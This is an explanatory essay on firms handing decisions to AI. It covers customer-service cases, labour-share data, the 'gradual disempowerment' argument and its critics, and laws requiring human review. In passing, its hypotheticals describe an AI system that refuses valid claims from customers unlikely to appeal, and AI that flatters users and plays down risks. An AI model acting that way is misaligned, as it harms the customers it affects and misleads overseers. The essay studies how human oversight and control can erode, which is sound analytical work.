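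In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

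Klarna restored a human option for customers who wanted one, but gave its AI assistant more of the work overall. That November, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Many reports had described the return of the human option as Klarna abandoning AI.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank apologised in August, said its assessment had been wrong, and let the employees keep their jobs.

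The case for the cuts was weak even by the bank's own figure. If a call-centre worker answers 30 calls a day, about 13 people could handle 2,000 calls a week. Cutting 45 jobs would make sense only if the calls were unusually long or the bank expected the system to take over many more calls.

Most of these figures measure how many conversations AI handles, not how many decisions it makes. Explaining a refund policy is a fairly fixed procedure, but deciding whether a grieving or angry customer deserves an exception takes judgment. Companies rarely disclose how often they let AI make those decisions. Salesforce may therefore have cut 4,000 support jobs while delegating a much smaller share of its difficult decisions to AI.

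### What slows or reverses delegation

An explanation can also commit the company to something. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

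The ruling means that a company can't avoid responsibility for an answer by having a machine give it, though a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Damages this small are unlikely to change many companies' decisions. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and makes such a mistake in one of every 10,000. If every affected customer sued and won the same amount, the company would pay about C$81,000 a year, far less than the wages of the people the chatbot replaces. Liability restrains companies more when each mistake is expensive, as in medical care, or when thousands of customers can sue together.

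Customers restrain companies more quickly when they can easily leave. Someone who dislikes Klarna's chatbot can pay another way next time, and the company noticed a problem with quality within about a year. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and can't switch after a bad decision. A patient may also not know that software was involved. That may be why pressure on health insurers has come mainly from journalists and lawsuits, years after the decisions.

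Employees can be even faster, because they see the workload directly. The reversal at Commonwealth Bank took about a month, but it depended on a union that could challenge the bank's figures and a tribunal that could hear the dispute. Many workers don't have that kind of support.

Connecting AI to a company's records and procedures is a more ordinary obstacle. In KPMG's second-quarter technology survey, 75% of leaders named data readiness and access among the biggest challenges to deploying agents. Running costs are another obstacle. Technology Magazine's *While AI scales, capabilities are tested* (2026), citing KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), reports that nearly half of business leaders said they had already scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. These firms may give the work back to people, switch to cheaper software, or stop doing the task. Because the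 price of a given level of AI tends to fall, firms that scaled back only because of cost may soon reverse the decision.

Senior executives surveyed by the consultancy EY (2026) said that controls are developing more slowly than deployment. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it exceeded approved spending limits. They might react faster to a dangerous error than to overspending. But at the invented insurer, which makes about ten wrong payments on an ordinary day, a fault that raised the error rate from 2% to 20% would cause 96 wrong payments a day, or 480 if the insurer took five days to pause the system.

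## What do labour-share figures show?

The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, should fall if machines take over more of the work. Statistical agencies publish it every quarter. In the US it is at a record low, but most of the fall came before generative AI, and the share can also change for reasons unrelated to who makes decisions.

### One economy, several labour shares

The labour share is total pay for work, including benefits, divided by the value of what an economy produces. Agencies publish different figures because they count different things. Suppose an economy produces 100 in a year. Employees receive 50. Self-employed people receive 10, about 6 as pay for their work and 4 as a return on their business. Another 16 covers depreciation, the loss of value as buildings and equipment wear out. The government produces 12 of the 100 and pays its employees 10.

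| What the agency counts | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay only | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Adding the work of the self-employed | 56 / 100 | 56% |
| The same, leaving out government | 46 / 88 | 52% |
| The whole economy, after depreciation | 56 / 84 | 67% |

Depreciation matters more as firms buy more servers and software, which lose their value within a few years. Replacing them takes income that neither workers nor owners can then spend, so the labour share of income, measured before depreciation, can fall even if owners get no richer.

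Workers in US businesses other than farms received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the most quoted US measure of the labour share. It covers businesses that produce about 76% of GDP, leaves out government, non-profits and households, and assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

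*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the labour share stayed around 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and has since fallen by about 11 points.

The Commerce Department instead divides employees' pay by gross domestic income. The result was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half (Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

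The global fall has been much smaller. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated in 2024 that the world's labour share was about 52%, down 1.6 percentage points in twenty years. This level isn't directly comparable with the US business figure, because it covers whole economies and treats the self-employed differently.

Some of the US decline is a change of label. Suppose a dentist who owns her clinic pays herself a salary of $200,000. To reduce her taxes, she reorganises the business and takes $100,000 as salary and $100,000 as profit. The measured labour share falls, though she does the same work and makes the same decisions. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such changes, according to econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

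### From tasks to shares

In the task model, ignoring profits, the labour share is the part of total cost that goes to tasks people do. Suppose it is 60%, and every task keeps a fixed share of total cost. If machines take over 5% of the work people do, the labour share falls by 3 points to 57%. If they take over tasks worth 5% of total cost, it falls to 55%.

Cost shares may change, though, because automation makes some tasks cheaper. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms use more of a task when its price falls. The table assumes that machines take over tasks worth 5% of all costs and do them for half the price.

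| Elasticity between tasks | What happens to spending on the cheaper tasks | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves, because firms need the same amount | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 55.8% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 55.0% |
| 2 | Doubles | 52.4% |

The labour share can stay stable even when firms automate many tasks, because cheaper machines can raise it. This can happen when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their work on worker rents, which means firms can't easily replace one task with more of another. With an elasticity of 0.5, if the cost of every task that machines do fell by half, including those they already did, labour's share would be about 63%. That is higher than before machines took over the extra tasks, even though people do fewer tasks.

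New tasks also raise the labour share if people do them. If the share fell from 60% to 55%, new human tasks would have to make up about 11% of all costs to bring it back to 60%.

Economists disagree about whether new tasks for people will keep appearing. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, some tasks always remain for people if useful tasks can be unlimited in complexity. If their complexity has a limit, machines eventually reach it and the wage share collapses, unless society reserves some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest. Nottingham gives two objections to the hopeful case. A new job may only recombine basic mental functions that machines can already perform, and high human wages give firms a reason to automate whatever people still do.

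### Explanations from before generative AI

Automation is one of at least five main explanations economists have offered for the long decline. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the annual loss from displacement rose to 0.70% and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. A net loss of 0.35% a year for thirty years would lower a labour share of 63% to about 57%.

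Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement largely from changes in industries' labour shares, which weakens this estimate. If a firm's labour share fell because it raised its prices, their method could count the fall as automation.

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributes roughly half of the global decline in labour's share of income to cheaper capital goods, especially computers. This explanation requires firms to buy so much more equipment when its price falls that their total spending on it rises. Many other studies find that firms don't respond that strongly.

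The growth of large, highly profitable firms could lower the labour share without any firm changing how it works. Suppose one firm pays out 70% of its output in wages and a rival pays 40%. If they produce the same amount, the industry's labour share is 55%. If the rival grows until it produces three quarters of the output, the share falls to 47.5%. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) finds that this kind of shift between firms explains most of the US decline. This finding doesn't rule out automation as a cause, since the rival may have grown because it automated first.

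The remaining explanations are trade and weaker bargaining power. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) calculate that growing exposure to imports could explain 3.3 points of the 3.9-point fall in payrolls' share of income over 25 years. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, Stansbury and Summers (2020) estimate that worker rents at US non-financial companies fell from 12% of net output in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s.

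These estimates can't all be correct if each measures a separate effect. In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) conclude that the literature explains the decline many times over. The causes overlap because an employer that can move work abroad or automate it can also resist a union's wage demands, so the same lost labour income could be counted in three studies, under a different cause each time.

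International evidence counts against technology as the whole explanation for falling labour shares. In *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) treat housing and self-employment the same way across countries. They find that labour's share fell clearly in the US but stayed fairly stable in most other advanced economies, even though firms there could buy the same computers and robots.

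### What can be attributed to AI since 2023?

In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), EY-Parthenon's chief economist, Gregory Daco, says the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of older automation, cost cutting and capital spending.

Inflation played a large part in the latest drop. The labour share changes by roughly the growth in hourly pay, minus productivity growth, minus the rise in the prices firms receive. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in US business rose 3.5%, productivity 2.1% and prices 4.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release. The labour share therefore fell by a little over 3%. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, and pay had still risen by 3.5%, the fall would have been about 1%. Roytburg attributes the inflation to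 oil, which has little to do with AI.

Even the size of that drop is uncertain. The quarterly changes listed in November in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) add up to a fall of only about 1.8% over the same year, so revisions removed almost half of the drop. In the third quarter, the labour share for nonfarm businesses was 1.6% lower than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026), a fall of a little under one percentage point.

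The labour share also varies with the business cycle. Before 2000, it typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the 2001 and 2008 recessions it fell more steeply and never properly recovered. Liberty Street Economics finds that its path since the pandemic looks more like the pre-2000 pattern, and that the share might not rise again until the expansion has lasted longer.

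AI can also lower the labour share through the profits of the companies that sell it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 54. Its chip designers and AI companies then add 2 of output and pay workers 0.4 of it. The labour share falls from 54% to 53.3%, even though no customer has used AI to replace a worker.

The available breakdowns can't easily separate these profits from the effects of using AI. Liberty Street Economics found that payrolls fell as a share of output between 2019 and 2024 because of changes within industries, and almost not at all because of shifts between them. But it used only fourteen broad sectors, so a chip company's growth within manufacturing would count as a change within an industry. Much of the spending on AI hardware also goes abroad. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026. The profits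 foreign manufacturers make on these computers are not part of US income.

Researchers try to isolate the effect of AI by comparing industries or firms that adopted more of it with those that adopted less. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tests whether jobs that consist mostly of carrying out work, rather than evaluating it, grew more slowly in industries that already used more AI. It finds no such pattern across industries between 2022 and 2025. The effect can't be isolated across broader sectors, because the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with the use of specialised software. Any of the three could have caused an industry to change after 2022.

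Evidence on particular groups of workers is stronger. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites studies in which demand or earnings fell for freelance writers and translators, and one in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. It also cites studies that found limited effects on the labour market as a whole. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, found modest effects on employment and productivity, and gives slow reorganisation and uneven adoption as likely reasons.

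Employment is a poor substitute for the labour share because a firm can keep all its staff while their pay falls behind its profits. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, studied the share directly, with data going back to 2000. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a 0.5% to 1.6% lower labour share, or about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points at the average share of 52%. But firms in a region that invents AI don't necessarily use it to make decisions, and most of the data predate generative AI.

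AI may have lowered the US labour share somewhat since 2023, perhaps more through the profits of AI suppliers than through the use of AI. The evidence doesn't support a specific number.

### A poor gauge of influence

The labour share measures what people earn, which may affect their political weight, but it is a poor measure of what they decide at work. The invented insurer illustrates how much the two can differ. Suppose its output is worth £20 million a year and each clerk costs £60,000.

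| Change at the claims desk | Fall in labour share | Claims a person approves each day |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts recommending, and 18 clerks leave | 5.4 points | 480, as before |
| The system starts paying, with a sample checked first | 0.3 points | From 480 to 24 |
| The insurer drops the sample | 0.3 points | From 24 to 0 |

The insurer's labour share falls most while people still have formal authority over every claim. It hardly changes when they lose that authority, because two minutes of approval cost so little in wages. If the insurer had moved its last two clerks to answering phones at the same pay, its labour share wouldn't have changed at all.

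A pay cut can also lower the labour share while people keep making the decisions. If an insurer that spends 60% of its income on staff wins a dispute with its staff's union and cuts everyone's pay by 10%, its labour share falls to 54%, even though the same clerks still settle the same claims.

Another problem is that national figures combine the pay of chief executives and clerks. If a firm replaces ten managers earning £100,000 each with one executive earning £1 million, the labour share stays the same, even though one person now has the authority that ten people had before.

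A direct measure would have to test whether people affect the outcome. A firm could change the machine's recommendation in 100 past cases and give those cases to reviewers as part of their ordinary work, with safeguards so that nobody acts on the results. If the final decision follows the altered recommendation in 90 of them, the reviewers have little influence, whatever their job title. The firm could then change an important fact in the file and see whether the reviewers notice.

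The measure would also have to weight decisions by their stakes. If AI settles 1,000 refunds of £20 while people decide ten loans of £100,000, the company has automated 99% of those decisions, but they account for only 2% of the money. Weighting by money is imperfect too, since refusing a cheap medical test can do great harm. To follow the whole economy, a statistical agency would need to repeat such tests on a random sample of firms, using the same definition of a decision each time and including firms that have no reviewers left to test.

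## Could many such decisions by firms disempower people?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps. It can happen without AI rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it could eventually leave people unable to steer the economy, the state or their own culture, and that the loss could be permanent. Much of their argument is about governments, but it begins with choices like the invented insurer's.

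### The argument in steps

Kulveit and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI becomes a competitive substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Firms and governments that use the substitute do better than those that don't, so institutions come to rely less on people.
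4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and AI pursues whatever goals they still reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse.
6. People eventually lack the means to reverse the process.

People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have because institutions need them may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it. Suppose a government raises 100 in tax, 70 of it from people's pay and spending. A general strike that halves pay and spending costs the government 35. If AI companies' profits later supply 80 of the 100, the same strike costs it only 10. People can still vote, but the threat of a strike, which used to back up their votes, is much weaker.

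The nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This supports the idea that people have more power when their government needs them, but other factors matter too. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even the harshest oil state still depends on people to staff its police, and AI could remove that dependence too.

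David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated people well because they needed them.

People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If that spending doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, mostly through AI-run firms trading with each other, its share would fall to 7%, and most firms would have little reason to cater to consumers. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

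### How much of this depends on firms?

Firms contribute something to every step, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Step | What firms contribute | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | They need staff and customers | Good as a partial explanation; laws and elections matter too |
| AI becomes a competitive substitute | Some build the AI and others buy it | Strong for many tasks, weaker for whole jobs |
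| Institutions rely less on people | They cut staff and drop approvals | Early signs, clearest in software |
| Pressure to serve people weakens | Their workers lose bargaining power | Plausible for workers, largely untested for citizens |
| The losses reinforce each other | They lobby governments and shape the media | Lobbying is well documented; a runaway spiral is not |
| Reversal becomes too costly | They lose skilled staff and rebuild their work around AI | Good for single firms, speculative for societies |

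Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on firms to hand over authority to AI. AI may make decisions faster and better than people, and a firm can copy it for the cost of computing power, whereas a skilled person takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes that don't apply to software. And once a firm expects to automate a task, it has less reason to train people to do it, which makes automation more necessary later. This last pressure may already be visible in Britain, where executives who expect AI to cut jobs mostly plan to hire fewer people.

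There is less evidence that a company with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. Few firms are known to have stopped requiring human approval because a rival did, and neither the layoff-trap model nor labour-share figures show who approves decisions.

People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. More efficient teams could win even if their output reflects human values less well. A claims clerk on such a team might approve whatever her AI assistant proposes. She would have little influence over claims, but she would still be an employee and would appear in a survey as a human in the loop.

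Firms can also spread the problem to other institutions. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. An insurer that profits from automatic denials could similarly lobby against a law requiring a doctor to review them. But the tobacco industry eventually lost many political battles, so having money doesn't guarantee that a company's influence will keep growing.

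### From one missing approval to dependence

When the invented insurer drops its last checks, it can still go back to the old way of working by hiring twenty clerks. Suppose fast payments then attract so many customers that claims rise from 480 a day to 4,800. The old method would now require 200 clerks. If the insurer could train 25 a year, going back would take eight years, even though nobody at the company decided to make the delegation permanent.

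Meanwhile, the last people who know how to judge a claim leave or lose practice. A customer who disputes a refusal may get a human reviewer, but the reviewer has to work out why the system refused, perhaps from hundreds of details it weighed together. With 4,800 claims a day, another AI system may be the only practical way to examine many of these decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing AI decisions in government could also require more AI.

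Managers may also ask AI whether to delegate more. Suppose the system gets 2% of claims wrong, or 96 a day, but customers report only a quarter of the errors, mostly underpayments. The insurer's records show 24 errors a day, a rate of 0.5%. An old audit found that clerks got 1% of claims wrong. An AI assistant that studies these records will report that the system makes half as many mistakes as the clerks did, when it actually makes twice as many. The assistant can be honest and still recommend letting the system handle larger claims, because the insurer no longer collects evidence of the errors that customers don't report.

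Sometimes the advice to delegate will be right. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which company boards reject their AI's advice and their share prices collapse because the AI had a much better strategy. Those directors would keep their formal authority, but using it to overrule the AI would hurt the shareholders they work for.

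*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence in government. Human deliberation looks inefficient, so institutions delegate more. People's abilities then decline until they can't contest the decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. The first steps are plausible, but the claim that people irreversibly lose the ability to contest decisions is too strong. People who can no longer assess an insurance claim can still sue the insurer, switch to another, or vote for a government that promises to regulate insurers.

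*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a higher bar for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. One insurer without clerks falls far short of that, because it can hire them from its rivals. If every insurer dropped its clerks in the same decade, there would be nobody to hire, even though each decision had looked reversible to the firm that made it. A country could still train new clerks, but it would need several years, people able to teach them, and someone willing to pay.

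### Would directors still be in charge?

Shareholders elect a board of directors to supervise a company's managers. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, law professor Fagan (2026) expects this oversight to erode too. Fagan imagines a company whose tax software reads new tax rules and updates its own advice. The board must decide whether human specialists should double-check the updates, and its legal duty today may require these checks. But directors can generally rely on subordinates in good faith, and Fagan argues that the same should apply to algorithms. Once the software is better than the specialists, the board would only need to make sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that the latest version is installed.

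Fagan compares this with how accountants use calculators without checking the sums by hand. But anyone can test a calculator on sums with known answers. Tax advice may depend on how a court will interpret a new rule, and the company might not discover an error for years. Installing the latest version doesn't show that the advice is right. A decision such as whether to close a factory may never have a known right answer to test the machine against.

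The law sets some limits. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, and Fagan says the same limit applies across the country. Fagan also cites the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher, who holds that a board must keep some discretion to overrule any AI it delegates decisions to. These rules give shareholders and courts someone to hold responsible, but they mainly protect formal authority, since a board that accepted every AI recommendation would still satisfy the natural-person rule.

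Some other kinds of company may be able to operate without people. Someone could create a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow an algorithm, and then withdraw. Under a model US law, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days, but Fagan says the founders might be able to change this rule in their agreement. He thinks existing law probably prohibits businesses without human managers, though the limits are untested.

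Fagan makes a legal argument and offers no data on how boards use AI. The argument suggests that the erosion will be uneven. No corporation today operates without managers' discretion, Fagan writes, because nobody can write rules for every future event. Companies would be more likely to start with routine operations that can run on fixed rules, perhaps by moving them into separate entities.

### What if people own the machines?

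In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes the economic part of the argument. He argues that if people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are also people. They can have AI invest it for them, and governments can tax anything that AI systems earn for themselves. Davidson accepts that this would concentrate economic power in a small part of humanity, but doesn't see why everyone would lose it.

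Duvenaud replies with examples from history. English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and had the best political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. People who own a machine economy that they neither run nor understand might similarly keep their legal rights but lose control.

These examples are weaker than they first appear, because in both cases power passed to other people. English kings also lost power by force. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion. Duvenaud also admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep receiving a small share of the income forever.

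In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. Someone whose pension fund owns a tiny share of an insurer has no say today over how the insurer decides claims. Cowen expects many people to own AI and to keep each other in check, and he sees no good argument that AI systems would collude against humans.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that collusion isn't necessary, because each company lets its AI act freely to avoid losing to companies that do. He agrees that nobody was ever fully in charge, but says institutions used to lose the cooperation they needed if they treated people badly enough.

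Mowshowitz is right about collusion, since the argument by Kulveit and colleagues relies on ordinary competition. But the view that firms must remove people or lose is too general. A human check that costs about £1 a claim is a competitive advantage if it catches expensive errors and customers don't mind the delay.

### Whose interests would a loyal AI serve?

Davidson also argues that the danger depends largely on AI being misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what people want. Leaders with truthful AI could ask it where their choices would lead. If it warned them that they would lose control, they would have strong reasons to cooperate, and only a few countries and companies lead the field. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

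Duvenaud is much more pessimistic. According to the summary of the Wiblin interview, he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. The two estimates don't measure the same thing, since Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment. Both are personal judgments, and 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain.

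Even a perfectly loyal AI protects only the people or institutions it serves. If the insurer's system maximises profit, it may refuse valid claims from customers who are unlikely to appeal. A customer could use her own AI to write an appeal, but the insurer would need a reason to consider it, such as the risk of being taken to court or losing her to a competitor. Davidson's argument is therefore more reassuring for leaders and large shareholders than for the insurer's customers or former clerks.

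Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish or incompetent. An owner who wants claims settled fairly might get fairer settlements from a good system than from tired clerks. In that case, removing the clerks' approval would increase her influence over the result. Her influence depends on whether she can still find out that the system is wrong and get it changed.

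People would also have to want the truth. In a scenario that Davidson finds more convincing than expected, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but fewer and fewer people use it. Competition then pushes everyone else to give up more control, even though anyone who asks can get the warnings.

### Can governments and customers protect people's influence?

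Governments could tax income from AI or require a person to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop and then find that competition prevents it. Mowshowitz doubts that requiring human approval would achieve much if the reviewers don't understand the decisions and know they could lose their jobs for slowing things down.

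Many countries have kept expensive rules on pollution and workplace safety for decades despite foreign competition. A rule that costs insurers £1 a claim would probably survive too. A rule requiring a person to approve every financial trade would be much harder to keep, because traders abroad could act thousands of times faster.

If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend more on the state while the state depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the payments solve an economic problem by relying more on politics. People would have even less power with neither wages nor payments, but with redistribution their income would be only as secure as their political rights.

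People might also keep paying for human nurses, teachers or priests after machines could do the same work. This would preserve some jobs, wages and bargaining power, but it would do less to preserve influence over the rest of the economy. A strike by hairdressers would inconvenience their customers, but an automated insurer or tax office could carry on. Customers would also need money to pay for these services, and if most other jobs had gone, much of that money would have to come from the owners of machines or from the state.

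### Workers' influence and humanity's

Workers can lose influence even if humanity as a whole does not. When the invented insurer replaces its clerks, the clerks lose their wages and their say in how it treats customers. Its directors and shareholders may gain influence, because they no longer face staff who object to a policy. If most firms did the same, strikes would lose much of their force. Ordinary people could then have far less power than they do now, while owners and senior officials could have more than ever.

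This would concentrate power, and it requires only the early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the owners and officials must also lose control, whether because competition leaves them no choice or because they no longer understand the systems they nominally run. The evidence for this further step is thin, consisting mostly of analogies and of reasoning about incentives that don't yet apply to most institutions.

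Davidson finds it much more convincing that gradual change could concentrate power in a few people than that it could disempower everyone. Nobody would need to stage a coup, because the people at the top could let markets and cultural change take power away from everyone else. Firms' decisions to replace staff directly affect this risk, even if the owners never lose control of their machines.

In Duvenaud's account, people who had lost their jobs would have more time to protest, and AI could help them organise. A government that no longer needed their work might respond by restricting their freedom to demonstrate or travel. It might also choose to compensate them, particularly if they could still vote it out.

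### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' contain plenty of feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that AI could provoke stronger resistance than earlier machines because it threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so disempowerment is unlikely to advance at the same speed everywhere.

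This is a gap in the argument, though Kulveit and colleagues do argue that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it became a threat. Jedlička also acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed.

Firms sometimes reverse bad delegation, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia did and Klarna partly did. These cases show that firms can correct mistakes early, while customers or staff can still put pressure on them. They provide little evidence about whether a firm could do so ten years after its last experienced clerk has left.

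Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason for optimism, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them respond. Those advantages help only if people notice the problem in time. At the invented insurer, the records looked better after the checks stopped, so a manager waiting for clear evidence of a problem might not see any for a long time.

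Even an expensive arrangement can change if enough people want it to. Jedlička uses railways to illustrate lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo because so much comes to depend on them. Yet the United States replaced more than twenty incompatible track gauges with a common standard, a change the Civil War accelerated. Railway companies had to rebuild track and adapt their trains, but they still employed people who knew how to do both.

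## What would keep human oversight real?

Railway companies could convert their track because they still employed people who knew how. An insurer will keep people who can judge claims, and give them enough time to do it, only as long as it benefits from them. A remedy is therefore likely to last only if it changes what the firm gains by removing people from decisions.

### What a reviewer needs

To improve a decision, a reviewer needs information about the case and about what the machine did, the skill to judge both, enough time, and the authority to say no. Others must also be able to trace who was responsible, or neither the reviewer nor the managers who set her workload will have much reason to take care.

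Passi and Singh studied oversight in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, they conclude that people can intervene in time only if they know what an agent can and can't do, can observe its work, and can control what it has permission to do. The companies that build agents mostly offer ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and an approval request is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

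Even a complete record may be too long to help. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, a question with a two-word answer. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it.

Meeting these conditions costs the firm money, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an insurer makes a mistake in 2% of claims, each mistake costs a customer £1,000, and a reviewer who costs £1 per claim would catch half of them. Her work saves customers an average of £10 per claim. But if complaints and lost business make the insurer bear only 5% of the harm, her work saves it 50p per claim. The insurer gains 50p per claim by dropping her, and would keep her only if it bore more than 10% of the harm.

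### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars firms from making decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the firm must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

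Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a firm can argue that it doesn't apply if a clerk glances at each refusal before it goes out. Her signature may then be worth more than £1 a claim to the insurer, even if she never catches an error. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect most AI systems to escape Article 22 because a person plays some part. Their title refers to using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safer than it is. The UK's data protection regulator says that human input must be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues find that suppliers rarely explain how they achieve this.

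In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for firms to avoid explaining credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA didn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was calculated.

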